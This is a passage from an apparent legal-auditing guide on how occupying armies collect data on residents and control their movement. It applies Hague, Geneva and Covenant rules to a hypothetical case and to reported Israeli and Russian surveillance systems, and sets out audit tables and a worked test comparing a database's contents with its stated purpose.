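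State A occupies part of neighbouring State B after several months of war. It quietly routes the area's internet traffic through a state-owned telecom company's servers in State A, where it records and screens residents' browsing, messages and calls. Its soldiers use a reporting tool on their phones to collect identifying details from as many residents as they can, and an algorithm uses them to give every inhabitant a security score. Almost every day, soldiers stop people at checkpoints, photograph them, and ask about their work, relatives, politics, religion and sexual orientation. In the most heavily patrolled neighbourhoods, people go out and visit their families less often.

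State A says all of this is necessary for security, but insurgent activity has not fallen much, and some of the state's own security officials doubt that the programme helps. A leaked internal note describes the street collection as "making all of them pay the price for any insurgent activity".

Grote begins with Article 43, under which a security measure that disrupts civil life must be the least intrusive one that can credibly achieve its aim. Residents' sexual orientation has no apparent bearing on security. Grote finds partial incompatibility, so State A could still defend some data collection.

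The analysis sets out two readings of "respect for the person" in Article 27. The broad reading includes private life, so the mass interception of private messages is unlawful because it destroys the core of the right. The narrow reading protects moral integrity and the ability to lead an ordinary social and family life. Even on this reading, State A must show that the interference is necessary and not arbitrary, which it cannot do for a programme that collects everything from everyone. The fall in family visits is the most useful fact for an auditor, because interviews and surveys can establish it without access to State A's computers.

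To assess collective punishment under Article 33, Grote looks for signs of intent. She considers whether soldiers choose people without individual suspicion, whether the length and severity of the measure fit a punitive purpose, and whether it looks like retaliation for particular acts by civilians. The checkpoint questioning is indiscriminate and has no end date, and the leaked note ties it to insurgent attacks, so she concludes it is most likely a collective punishment. She adds that this finding would be hard to sustain for a narrow and transparent programme.

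In the human rights half of the analysis, State A's interference must have a clear, accessible and precise legal basis, pursue a legitimate aim, be necessary and proportionate, and leave the essence of the right intact. It fails the first condition. State A relies on Article 43 of the Hague Regulations and Article 64 of the Geneva Convention, but neither sets out when or how an army may collect, screen or store personal data. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, also expects a separate decision on each interference, and bulk collection by its nature involves no such decisions.

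Whether the data collected in the scenario count as property is a disputed side issue. Grote thinks they are probably not private property, but the ICRC's 2025 Commentary counts data among the property that an occupier may not destroy. Just Security's survey of the Commentary's passages on technology finds the ICRC's view reasonable but premature. An auditor therefore does better to base a finding about surveillance on Article 27.

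The scenario favours the critic, since real auditors seldom have a leaked note that states a punitive purpose. Without the note, the finding on Article 33 would probably drop to undetermined, because an army can also carry out indiscriminate and open-ended checks out of caution or poor planning. The findings on Article 27 and on privacy would stand, since they depend on how much State A collects and from whom. The fact that insurgent activity has not fallen is also weaker evidence than it looks, because attacks might have risen without the programme. An auditor with limited time would therefore start with the scope of collection and establish it from forms, database fields and interviews.

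### When the occupier rejects human rights law

Grote's analysis reaches the same result for State A under occupation law and under the Covenant, but the two have different requirements. An army could satisfy occupation law by collecting only the information it needs from people it has reason to suspect, and still violate the Covenant because it never published a rule on such collection. It therefore matters whether the Covenant applies and how it fits with occupation law.

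Occupation law has gaps. The Federmann Cyber Security Center's *Privacy and Data Protection in Times of Armed Conflict* describes a hypothetical captain who turns to human rights law to fill them and finds little guidance on how to do so. Under the complementary approach, both bodies of law apply and lawyers interpret each in light of the other. Under the alternative, *lex specialis*, the more specific rule prevails where two conflict. This is hard to apply because occupation law is more specific about what an occupier may do, while human rights law is more specific about surveillance and personal data, so either could be treated as the special rule. If occupation law prevails, human rights law's requirement of a precise legal basis could disappear.

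The most important recent ruling, the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), went the other way. The judges found that Russian law, the acts of the separatist "republics" and the acts of the Russian occupying authorities gave no valid legal basis for the measures at issue, so an order from the occupier was not enough by itself.

Auditors should therefore ask whether a rule exists, whether residents could read it, and whether occupation law allowed the army to make it. Article 64 thus helps answer a question under Article 17 of the Covenant. Russia was governing the areas as if it were their sovereign, so the judgment does not rule out every occupier's order. A published order that kept to the purposes in Article 64 would be more likely to be upheld.

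The case also bears on data, and EJIL:Talk!'s *Data Protection in Humanitarian Action* cites it for the systematic collection of information about residents' political views. Strasbourg Observers (2025) recounts how the court confronted its earlier ruling in *Georgia v. Russia (II)*, which had placed the active phase of hostilities outside the European Convention. The judgment gives auditors a second legal basis for findings about Russia's early screening of Ukrainian civilians. It covers events only up to 16 September 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention. Later systems must comply with the Covenant, which still binds Russia.

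Reading the two bodies of law together can also expand an army's powers. According to ULAG, a Ukrainian legal group, the court began to engage directly with the law of armed conflict in *Hassan v. United Kingdom* (2014). The court interpreted the right to liberty as allowing detention under the Geneva Conventions, although the European Convention does not list such detention among its permitted grounds. An occupier could use the same reasoning to ask a court to interpret the right to privacy in light of the occupier's power to take measures of control.

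Israel holds that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does not apply outside its own territory, a position it restated in a 2019 report to the Human Rights Committee. The United States has long taken a similar view. Their best argument is the text of Article 2, which obliges each state to respect the rights of people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". Read literally, this covers only people who meet both conditions.

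The International Court of Justice rejected this reading in 2004, relying on the Covenant's drafting history and purpose. It concluded that the drafters had not meant to release states from their obligations when they exercise jurisdiction abroad. The Court also observed that Israel had suspended only Article 9, on liberty, which leaves the privacy article unaffected.

The Court's view has broad support, but that support is stronger in some situations than in others. Zwanenburg finds wide agreement that the Covenant applies where a state effectively controls an area or a person. A more contested theory extends it to anyone on whom the state's conduct has a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect. The widely accepted view covers Mara at the turnstile. A Gaza resident whose telephone the Israeli army monitors from across the Yellow Line may be covered only under the contested theory.

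An audit can limit the effect of this dispute by reporting its findings under the Covenant separately. For a reader who rejects the Covenant, Articles 27 and 43 still limit the amount of data, and the bans on coercion and collective penalties still apply. That reader mainly loses the requirement of a precise public rule and the right to a remedy. Articles 64 and 65 provide a little of what the public rule requirement would, and Zwanenburg suggests that the duty to respect a person's honour could oblige an army to tell people that it is collecting their biometric data and why. That suggestion is not settled law.

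### Sorting the questions by the proof they need

Scenario 35 ends with a checklist for legal advisers. Under occupation law, the advisers ask whether the territory is occupied and whether the collection is the least injurious way to keep order, sustain civil life or protect the occupier. They ask whether it interferes with people's rights concerning their person, customs or family ties, and whether it wholly suspends any of those rights. They also ask about inhumane treatment, exposure to public curiosity, intimidation, punitive measures against whole groups, and private property.

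The human rights list covers whether the treaties apply, whether the processing interferes with private life, whether it has a clear and accessible legal basis, and whether its purpose is permissible. It then covers the amount and type of data, the balance between harm and benefit, and the essence of the right.

This order makes sense for a lawyer, but an auditor would rather group the questions by what it takes to answer them, because that determines which ones an outside group can answer without the army's cooperation.

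For some prohibitions, records are almost enough to show a violation. If the list of inputs to Mara's security score includes her religion, and her religion raises the score, the auditor has found an adverse distinction. If a standing order tells soldiers to refuse passage to anyone who will not name their relatives, the order is strong evidence of coercion. If the army's published orders contain nothing about the database, the legal basis for it is missing. The auditor must still establish that each document is genuine and that soldiers acted on it.

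Testimony can help reveal practices that no public order mentions. *An International Right to Privacy* (Waters, 2019) begins with a letter published in 2014 by reservists of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence agency, who refused to serve on West Bank missions because of mass surveillance of civilians who took no part in hostilities. The reservists were anonymous, so an auditor would want a second source before relying on their account of any particular incident.

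The balancing tests in Article 43, the last paragraph of Article 27 and the Covenant's necessity and proportionality conditions need measurements as well as records. The auditor supplies numbers like those from the turnstile trial, which can rule out some justifications. A measure that catches and deters nobody is not necessary, and one that gathers data unrelated to security goes further than it needs to. In less extreme cases, the numbers only narrow the disagreement.

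Intent and status are the hardest things to measure. For example, the turnstile might refuse residents of a village after one man there throws a grenade. If the commander's order gives the grenade as the reason for penalising the village, it shows both the rule and its purpose. If the turnstile's settings contain only the list of identity numbers, the refusals could be part of a search for the man. According to Just Security's account of the 2025 Commentary, officials' statements, the surrounding circumstances and whether the measure outlasts its stated purpose can all help show why it was imposed. If soldiers arrest the man on Tuesday and the turnstile keeps refusing his neighbours until Sunday, the search doesn't explain the refusals after his arrest.

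Just Security's article proposes inferring punitive intent whenever the actual harm is disproportionate to the stated security purpose. That would let auditors use measurements as evidence of intent. Because this inference is the article's own addition to the ICRC's criteria, an auditor should present it as supporting evidence.

Whether a measure meant to deter can be a collective penalty is disputed. Israel has long defended demolishing the homes of militants and their families as deterrence rather than punishment, and its Supreme Court has generally agreed. On the article's reading, which it presents as consistent with the Commentary, deliberately using a group's suffering to deter others is a collective penalty. An audit that finds clear evidence of a deterrent purpose should explain that the result depends on which view the reader accepts.

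Similarly, a system's output can show how the army classified someone, but it does not settle her legal status. A score of 0.87 does not make Mara a fighter, and a register entry that gives her an occupier's passport does not by itself remove her protection.

The table applies this sorting to the main duties. The rules on transfer, internment, property and attack need questions of their own.

| Duty | Testable question | Evidence needed | What remains a legal judgement |
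|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Article 43: public order and civil life | How have journeys to work, school and clinics changed since the system began? | Dated crossing logs, attendance and clinic records, figures from similar towns | Whether the army did enough to limit the disruption |
| Hague Article 46 and Geneva Article 27: respect for person, family and religion | What do soldiers record about residents, and do people avoid relatives or worship as a result? | Data-entry forms, database fields, surveys, interviews | Whether "person" includes private life, and whether the system destroys the core of a right |
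| Geneva Article 27: no adverse distinction | Does the system use race, religion or political opinion, and do its errors fall more heavily on one group? | List of inputs and weights, error rates by group | Whether an objective reason justifies the difference |
| Geneva Article 27: necessary security measures | Would a less harmful measure work about as well? | Incident records, trials of alternatives, counts of wrong stops | Which aims are legitimate, and how much harm a given gain can justify |
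| Geneva Article 31: no coercion | What happens to a resident who refuses to answer? | Orders, recordings, matching accounts from residents and soldiers | Whether the pressure amounts to coercion |
| Geneva Article 33: no collective penalties | Does the restriction cover people nobody suspects, and does it outlast the stated threat? | Orders, officials' statements, a dated list of incidents and restrictions | Whether the purpose was to punish or intimidate |
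| Geneva Article 64: limits on new law | Which rule authorises the system, and when did the army publish it? | Military orders, official gazettes | Whether the rule was essential for a permitted purpose |
| Covenant Article 17: lawful interference | Does a public rule set out who may collect what, when, and for how long? | Text of the rule, retention settings, access logs | Whether the Covenant applies, and whether the occupier's rule counts as law |
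| Covenant Article 17: no arbitrary interference | Does someone decide on each interference, and could the army collect less? | Authorisation records, comparison of the data held with the data used | Whether the interference is proportionate |

The answers to the necessity questions depend heavily on who bears the burden of proof. If the army will not disclose how many borrowed cards its turnstile has detected, its silence counts against it under the Covenant, because the Human Rights Committee expects a state to demonstrate that a restriction is necessary. An auditor could then fairly record a breach of Article 17.

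Occupation law is less clear on the burden of proof, and in *Beit Sourik* Israel's High Court gave special weight to the commander's military judgement. If the auditor relies on Article 27 alone, "undetermined" is the safer finding unless outside evidence shows that a milder measure would have worked. The European Court's judgment on Ukraine gives some support for a firmer approach, since the judges drew inferences from independent monitors' limited access. An auditor who wants to draw similar inferences should record each request for information and the army's answer.

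## Auditing surveillance and the collection of personal data

Mara notices the camera at the checkpoint but not the copying, storing and comparing that follow, and an audit of surveillance mostly has to examine those later steps. The simplest way to do this is to follow her data. Zwanenburg divides military biometrics into development, deployment, enrolment, storage, matching and sharing, and finds legal duties at every stage. He is writing about faces and fingerprints, but the same stages work for telephone calls and internet traffic if enrolment covers any kind of collection.

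| Stage | Main duties | Record that would show compliance | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Assess likely effects; avoid adverse distinction | Trials on local faces in field conditions | Developers test on clearer images or other populations |
| Deployment | Publish a legal basis; show necessity and proportionality | Dated order giving purpose, area, alternatives and review date | The purpose widens without a new decision |
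| Enrolment | Respect the person; do not coerce; collect the minimum | Reason for enrolling each person, notices, rules for refusals | Soldiers enrol everyone they meet |
| Storage | Keep data secure, and only as long as the purpose requires | Deletion and access logs | The army keeps data because it can |
| Matching | Avoid acting against the wrong person | Score, threshold, source image and action taken | Soldiers treat a match as proof |
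| Sharing | Keep to the original purpose; do not assist others' violations | Transfer logs and written agreements | Another unit uses the data for something nobody assessed |

Armies hold nearly all the records in the third column. Outside investigators have had to work from testimony, leaked documents and network measurements, which reveal much more about some stages than others.

### Development and deployment

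Zwanenburg argues that the assessment that human rights law requires should happen twice, once while developers design a system and again before an army uses it in a particular place.

Israel's use of facial recognition in Gaza shows why the second assessment matters. Engadget's *Israel's military reportedly used Google Photos to identify civilians in Gaza* recounts a New York Times investigation from March 2024, based on interviews with Israeli officers. The Tel Aviv company Corsight advertised software that could recognise people in darkness, from drones, and with less than half the face visible. An officer in Unit 8200 found that it often performed poorly on grainy images and on hidden or injured faces. Injuries were foreseeable among people fleeing bombardment, so an auditor would ask for the army's own trial on such images, dated before the first use.

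The assessment should also cover evasion. Zwanenburg notes that specially patterned glasses or hats can make a face recognition system fail. If a wanted man can avoid recognition this way while ordinary residents remain fully exposed to it, the army will struggle to justify the system as necessary.

The most useful document at deployment is the order that states the purpose. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF enhances wartime surveillance, deploys facial recognition in Gaza* reports that the army first used facial recognition in Gaza to look for hostages. After the ground offensive began, the army increasingly used it to find anyone with ties to Hamas or other armed groups, according to the same article. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, adds that the programme grew to collect and catalogue Palestinians' faces.

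These purposes need very different amounts of data. Hamas and its allies took about 250 hostages, so software searching for them needs about 250 people on its watchlist and can discard every other face within seconds. A search for members of armed groups needs a list of thousands, and a catalogue keeps data on everyone. The necessity of finding hostages, which few would dispute, doesn't justify the catalogue. An auditor would want a separate, dated decision for each step, with reasons.

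According to The Jerusalem Post, the three security officials spoke to the New York Times because they thought the programme misused time and resources. Their inside view is some evidence that the programme was not necessary, but they were anonymous and their complaint was about efficiency. The legal basis is easier to assess. Israel had not disclosed the programme, so residents could not have read any rule governing it. If the Covenant covers people at an Israeli checkpoint in Gaza, that is enough to show a breach of Article 17.

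### Enrolment in Hebron and at the Gaza crossings

The best evidence about enrolment concerns Blue Wolf, a smartphone app that Israeli soldiers use in the West Bank. A soldier photographs a resident, and the app compares the face with a database and signals whether to detain the person. According to the Haaretz reporter Shezaf's summary of a November 2021 Washington Post investigation, soldiers competed to supply pictures in an organised effort to photograph residents of Hebron. The Post reported prizes such as a night off for the unit that took the most. Its account relied on former soldiers, some of whom had given testimony to Breaking the Silence, an Israeli veterans' group that opposes the occupation.

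Blue Wolf draws on a larger database, Wolf Pack. Amnesty International's *Israel using previously-unreported facial recognition system to 'automate apartheid' against Palestinians* describes Wolf Pack as recording each resident's address and family members, and whether the army wants that resident for questioning. Former soldiers told the Post that the database also held a security rating for each person. No investigator has published the database's structure, so these descriptions rest on testimony.

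The competition matters most here because it shows how soldiers chose whom to photograph. A soldier trying to win a night off photographs whoever is easiest to stop. The witnesses took the pictures themselves, so their testimony is strong evidence of how people were chosen, though they could know much less about how long the army kept the pictures. The army told the Post that it was carrying out routine security operations and trying to improve Palestinians' quality of life. If the testimony is accurate, neither aim explains why a unit should be rewarded for taking more pictures.

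Amnesty found that the databases behind the military's cameras in Hebron hold only Palestinians' data, according to The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians*. Israeli settlers live in the same part of the city. If the stated purpose is to prevent violence on streets where members of both groups have committed it, a database of one group doesn't fit that purpose, even though the army can argue that settlers fall under Israeli civil law and police. In that case, the auditor should ask the army to justify the difference under Article 27. The army responded to Amnesty that it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations".

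In Gaza, enrolment took place while people were fleeing. On 23 November 2023 the UN's humanitarian office reported that soldiers were ordering displaced people to show identity papers and undergo what appeared to be a face scan. The research group Forensic Architecture later identified permanent and temporary checkpoints with remotely controlled cameras. The Intercept (2024) described this as a dragnet that scanned ordinary people as they looked for food and safety. UN observation and image analysis together establish that the checkpoints and cameras existed, but not whether the army kept the scans of people it let through. The evidence for that is the intelligence officers' statement that the programme catalogued faces.

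Zwanenburg proposes a duty of notice, which an army could meet by putting up a sign where the system operates. He accepts exceptions, such as when the army is trying to identify a fighter as a target. A checkpoint in plain view has little need for secrecy, so missing signs there would be useful evidence for an auditor and easy to record.

### Whether a compulsory face scan is coercion

People in those queues could not realistically refuse to be scanned. Emelie Andersin argues in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* that this could make the scans unlawful under Article 31, which bans coercing protected persons. She relies on the ICRC's reading that the ban covers pressure of every kind, "direct or indirect, obvious or hidden". Soldiers reportedly used gunfire to move people through the checkpoints, and this intimidation also forced them to give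 up their biometric data. If a face template counts as "information", the army used coercion to obtain it. The Convention allows some compulsion in a lawful evacuation, but Andersin points out that the ICRC, Human Rights Watch and UN experts considered the evacuation order of 13 October 2023 unlawful.

Her argument depends on the word "information", which naturally refers to things a person knows and could keep quiet about, such as where a brother is hiding. The European Court of Human Rights drew a similar line in *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), holding that the right not to incriminate oneself does not extend to material that exists independently of a suspect's will, such as blood samples. A face fits that description better than an answer to a question does. However, the drafters wrote "in particular to obtain information", so coercion for other purposes is also forbidden. Taken to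 its limit, that reading would outlaw every order at a checkpoint, which is plainly contrary to Article 27.

Other scholars find no general ban. Andersin cites Alison Mitchell, who thinks the law of armed conflict does not directly prohibit face recognition, and Zwanenburg and Emily Crawford, who think it may restrict collection from particular groups of protected people. Talbot's *Automating occupation* found the law flexible but incomplete. Rules such as respect for the person are general enough to cover technology that did not exist in 1949, but no article specifies how long an army may keep facial data or who may search it.

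Armies also have real arguments for compulsory scans. A voluntary scan would be useless for finding a hostage-taker, who would decline it. Truzman, a researcher at the pro-Israel media-monitoring group HonestReporting, writes in *What the Guardian Didn't Explain About Amazon's Facial Recognition Tool* (2026) that he used commercial face recognition software to help identify three men linked to a murder on 7 October. Israel has also presented automated checkpoints as a way to shorten queues, which is a benefit under Article 43 if the records show shorter queues. But faster passage only requires verifying a resident's identity, and a biometric template on the resident's own card is enough for that.

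The consequence of refusing the scan is a better guide for an auditor than the disputed word "information" in Article 31. If Mara can show her card to a soldier instead, with a few minutes' delay, coercion is hard to argue. If refusing means she cannot reach the hospital or leave an area under bombardment, the case for coercion is strong. The army's instructions for handling refusals would settle which situation applies, and if they are unavailable, residents' accounts from the same checkpoint on the same day can settle it. An auditor should also test the scan under Article 27, which does not depend on the meaning of "information".

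### Calls and internet traffic

An occupier can collect communications without a checkpoint, so auditors need different evidence, such as internet routing data. On 30 April 2022, internet service in Russian-occupied Kherson went down. When it returned, a local provider's traffic was running through a company in Crimea and on into Russian networks. NetBlocks, which monitors internet outages, and the American network company Cloudflare could both see this from abroad because networks announce their traffic routes to one another. The traffic went back to Ukrainian routes within days, then moved to Russian ones again at the end of May.

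This evidence is unusually solid because any engineer can check archived routing data. It establishes the traffic's path and the dates, but not that anyone read the traffic, although Russian law requires operators to install equipment that gives the security service access. Russia could argue that Article 53 of the Hague Regulations lets an occupier seize equipment for transmitting news, even private equipment, if it returns it and pays compensation when peace is made. It could also argue that restoring a broken connection is part of maintaining civil life. The return to Ukrainian routes in early May weakens this second defence because it suggests that a working alternative existed. Neither defence covers reading everyone's messages, which was the invented state's error in Scenario 35. On public evidence, an auditor can record that Russia put itself in a position to intercept residents' traffic,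 but must leave undetermined whether it did so.

The largest documented store of communications belongs to Unit 8200. In August 2025 the Guardian and the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the unit had kept recordings of Palestinians' mobile calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022. The reporting relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence. Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, roughly equal to 200 million hours of audio. Sources said the project aimed for "a million calls an hour" and that the unit usually kept calls for about a month. In September 2025 Microsoft said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and it disabled some services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

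An auditor can check these figures against each other. A million calls an hour for 30 days is 720 million calls. If calls average two minutes, that is 24 million hours of audio, about an eighth of the 200 million hours the storage could hold. Either the unit kept calls for much longer than a month, it stored a great deal besides calls, or much of the data belonged to other units, as the reporters acknowledged it might. The arithmetic doesn't show which explanation is right, but the gap gives an auditor a specific reason to ask for deletion logs.

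Data Center Dynamics, citing an earlier investigation by +972 and Local Call, reports that Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate also moved surveillance data, including billions of audio files, to Amazon's cloud, and that on rare occasions it used the data to confirm air strikes in Gaza. Responsible Statecraft's *IDF using Amazon cloud to store intel on 'everyone' in Gaza* quotes from a recording in which Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded the army's computing centre, told an industry conference in July 2024 that the army was using cloud services. The account of what the army stored there, however, comes from anonymous sources.

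Zwanenburg finds that an army has a duty to keep stored data no longer than its purpose requires, and a duty to protect it with reasonable measures such as encryption and limits on access. He cites the scholar Asaf Lubin, who derives the duty to protect data from the duty of "constant care" for civilians in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. In Lubin's view, an occupying power breaks the law of armed conflict if it collects detailed personal data and neglects basic security, so that outsiders steal the data and harm follows. Others read constant care as a duty to prevent physical harm, so an auditor should treat Lubin's extension as a proposal. On retention, one precedent is the database of three million Iraqis' fingerprints that the United States collected and kept when its troops left in 2011.

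The content of stored calls matters as much as their number. Waters reports that 43 veterans of Unit 8200 alleged in a 2014 letter that the unit prioritized details such as adultery and sexual orientation, which it could use to blackmail people into becoming informers. They also wrote that the most junior person often decided whether to tap someone's telephone, without approval from above. An army spokesman replied that most of the signatories were support staff. If the blackmail allegation is right, it describes a much clearer case of coercion than any face scan. A system with a field for sexual orientation, or search terms that look for it, would corroborate the letter, which had no supporting documents.

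### The Rolling Stone photographs

On 16 November 2026 the Guardian reported that an Israeli army department called Rolling Stone had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv in early 2024. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, the department told Amazon it wanted to use Rekognition, the company's image-analysis service, for a face recognition project. The department runs a database, also called Rolling Stone, on millions of residents of Gaza and the West Bank. NEWSru.co.il's *Guardian* (2026) lists its contents as personal details, identity-card photographs, relatives, work permits and checkpoint crossings.

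The reporters relied on leaked documents and military sources. The Israeli news site ynet notes that the article did not show the documents, and the army declined to comment. Truzman points out that both reporters worked on a documentary about Israeli surveillance, which the Guardian disclosed at the end of the article. These points do not disprove the report, but an auditor would treat the upload as well sourced but unconfirmed.

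BriefTea's *Israel Uploaded 3.5m Photos Of Palestinians To Amazon Face-Scanning Tool*, a short summary that credits Haaretz, says it is unclear whether the system ever became operational. Consistent with this, Skai.gr's *Πώς παρακολουθεί το Ισραήλ τους Παλαιστίνιους με τη βοήθεια υπηρεσίας της Amazon* (2026) ("How Israel monitors Palestinians with the help of an Amazon service") says the department was exploring face recognition at the time. NEWSru.co.il adds that the reporters could not establish whether the upload included photographs from the Gaza checkpoints.

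Accounts of the report also differ on what Israel did with Rekognition. The Jerusalem Post writes that the army used it to identify both hostages and suspected militants. Skai.gr mentions it only in connection with hostages, and says the army used unspecified face recognition technology on suspects. Truzman reads the original as Skai.gr does, so an auditor shouldn't cite the report as evidence that Rekognition led to anyone's arrest.

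The figure of 3.5 million counts photographs, and one person may have several. It could therefore cover most of the about 5.5 million people in Gaza and the West Bank, or a much smaller group with many images each. An auditor could quickly determine which is true from a list of the files with an identity number for each.

If some of the images came from identity cards, they raise a problem whether or not matching ever began. Residents need those cards, and Israel controls the register used to issue them. Mara's photograph was supposed to show a soldier that the card is hers. Making it searchable by face is a new use, and Zwanenburg holds that an army should use biometric data only for the purpose for which it collected them. The public evidence doesn't establish whether matching took place. If the documents are genuine, the upload was itself large-scale processing that needed its own assessment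 and legal basis, and no record of either is public.

### What follows a match, and who receives it

An auditor should ask whether the army treated Rekognition's results as leads to verify or as sufficient grounds for detention, a question Truzman raises in criticising the Guardian. Amazon's guidance provides one benchmark. For public-safety uses, Amazon recommends a similarity threshold of at least 99% and human review before any decision, and it warns that even a 99% score does not guarantee that two images show the same person.

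The case of the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha shows how a match can lead to detention. Israel Hayom (2024), citing the New York Times investigation, reports that soldiers separated him from other travellers at a checkpoint in central Gaza on 19 November 2023. Israeli officials told the Times that cameras had identified him and that he was on a list of wanted people. Soldiers interrogated him for two days, then returned him to Gaza without explanation.

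Abu Toha's case shows why an audit should record false matches separately from watchlist errors. According to Engadget, the officer described false matches and cases in which the software identified a Palestinian correctly but wrongly flagged him as having ties to Hamas. If the software identified Abu Toha correctly, the mistake was in the watchlist, and better face recognition would not have corrected it. An auditor therefore needs both the match score and the reason the person was on the watchlist. The software Israel used may not have preserved the score. Israel supplemented Corsight with Google Photos, which an official told The Intercept's source worked better than the alternatives. Google Photos is a consumer product that groups similar faces without showing a score or letting the user set a threshold.

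Sharing a watchlist spreads its errors. Zwanenburg warns that passing biometric data to an agency with a different mandate may be disproportionate, and that a state risks responsibility for assisting violations if it supplies targeting data to a partner that routinely breaks the rules on attack. Some military coalitions reduce the risk by letting a partner submit a fingerprint and learn only whether a match exists and whom to contact. Any further disclosure then requires a separate decision, which leaves a record. When every unit can open the same central database, as many Israeli units reportedly can with Rolling Stone, no transfer takes place, so the auditor has to look for access logs. These would show, for instance, whether an officer choosing targets had opened a record that a clerk created for a work permit.

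### Comparing a database with its stated purpose

Auditors can combine these stages in one test of whether the army's stated purpose explains why each group of people is in the database and why it stores each kind of data about them. Suppose the army publishes two purposes for the database of 50,000 people behind Mara's turnstile. It wants to check that people crossing are the rightful holders of their cards, and to spot people wanted for attacks. The auditors sort the records by why each person was enrolled.

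| People enrolled | Number | Needed to check cards | Needed to spot wanted people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People wanted for a particular attack | 400 | No | Yes |
| Permit holders who use the checkpoint | 22,100 | Yes | No |
| Relatives of wanted people | 6,500 | No | No |
| Children too young to hold a card | 9,000 | No | No |
| Others whom soldiers photographed in the street | 12,000 | No | No |

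Neither purpose explains why the database includes the last three groups, which contain 27,500 people, or 55% of the total. The auditors can estimate this share from a random sample. If they draw 500 records and 275 belong to those groups, the true share is very probably between 51% and 59%.

The auditors then do the same for the data fields, using in this example the ones NEWSru.co.il lists for Rolling Stone. Checking a card requires a face template, a card number and the permit's expiry date, but not a list of relatives. A list of relatives could help find one of the 400 wanted people, but only if it is that person's list. Crossing records could help investigators in the weeks after an attack, so the auditors ask how far back investigators have searched. If no search in three years went back more than 30 days, the army has no evident need for the older records.

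The army's best reply is to add a third purpose, identifying unknown attackers. Investigators can identify an attacker caught on camera only if that person is already enrolled, and nobody knows in advance who the next attacker will be. This is a serious argument, but without limits it would justify enrolling everybody. The auditors first check whether the army adopted this purpose before or after they asked, and then look at the results. Suppose investigators ran 40 such searches in three years and correctly named 12 attackers. Eleven were permit holders or already wanted, one was a man whom soldiers had photographed in the street, and none was a child or someone enrolled as a relative.

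For the 15,500 relatives and children, the auditors can record a breach of Article 27, and of Article 17 of the Covenant, because the army has shown neither a need for their enrolment nor any use of it. Deterrence is a weak justification if the army never told them they were enrolled. For the 12,000 others, a lawyer has to judge whether naming one attacker in three years justifies enrolling their faces. Most lawyers would probably call this disproportionate, but the auditors should present that as a judgement. If the army deleted the three groups' records and all crossing records older than 30 days, the auditors would find no breach within the stated scope. If it refused to disclose the categories, they could still record a breach of the Covenant, but the result under Article 27 alone would be undetermined.

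The same test gives different results for the documented systems. Soldiers in Hebron described competing to take photographs. By their accounts, many of the people enrolled through Blue Wolf were in the position of the 12,000, with no reported gain to weigh against their enrolment. There is a good case for a breach if a second set of witnesses or an order confirms the competition. For Rolling Stone, investigators know which fields the database contains and roughly how many people it covers, but not how long the army keeps each field or who searches it. They cannot judge proportionality until someone obtains the query logs.

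## Auditing control over movement, residence and homes

Mara may never learn that the army kept her photograph, but she knows at once when the turnstile stays shut. Refusals, evictions and demolitions happen openly, on known dates, to people who can describe them. Outside investigators can therefore document these systems' effects on residents much better than the software itself.

### The rules on moving, staying and keeping a home

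Article 12 of the Covenant gives everyone lawfully in a territory the right to move freely within it and to choose where to live. A state may restrict that right only by law, and only where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or other people's rights. In a 1999 comment, the Human Rights Committee added that the law must set precise criteria and that restriction must stay the exception. An auditor can test whether restriction is still the exception by counting. If residents need a permit for nine roads out of ten, the army has made restriction the norm. The ICJ applied Article 12 to the West Bank in 2004, when it found that Israel's separation barrier impeded residents' freedom of movement.

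Article 49 of the Fourth Geneva Convention forbids an occupier to deport or forcibly transfer protected persons, whatever its motive. It may evacuate an area if the residents' security or imperative military reasons demand it, but it must keep them inside the occupied territory unless that is impossible, and return them home as soon as hostilities in the area have ceased. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that threats, duress and a coercive environment can be enough to make a transfer forcible, even without physical force. *Erasing anything Palestinian* (Amnesty International, 2026) describes Area C as roughly 60% of the West Bank, under full Israeli civil and security control. In 2024 the ICJ applied similar reasoning there, finding that evictions, demolitions and restrictions on movement and residence often left Palestinians little choice but to leave.

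Article 53 prohibits the occupier from destroying property unless military operations make the destruction "absolutely necessary". This exception is much narrower than the one for security measures in Article 27.

Article 78 allows the army to intern people it considers dangerous, or assign them a place to live, for imperative reasons of security. The army must follow a regular procedure with a right of appeal, decide appeals as quickly as possible, and review any decision that stands, if possible every six months. In the *Ajuri* case of 2002, Israel's High Court applied the article to the army's plan to move three relatives of attackers from the West Bank to Gaza. The court allowed two of the moves and cancelled the third, because the army may assign residence only to people who are themselves dangerous, and not in order to deter others. On that reasoning, the army can't assign someone a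 residence just because a database lists him as a wanted man's brother.

Software can have the effect of an Article 78 order without anyone issuing one. If an officer changes a setting and the turnstile stays locked to Mara for a year, she is confined to her town much as she would be under an assigned-residence order, but she has no decision to appeal. An auditor should look for long runs of refusals against the same person and ask for the order behind each run. If no order exists, there is a good argument that the army has evaded Article 78.

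### Red Wolf at the Hebron checkpoints

Israel controls the part of Hebron called H2, where about 33,000 Palestinians and 800 settlers live. Soldiers at checkpoints there use a face recognition system called Red Wolf, which Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) brought to public attention. Many residents have to go through Checkpoint 56 to reach work, school or a clinic, and Amnesty's researchers counted at least 24 cameras on its exterior.

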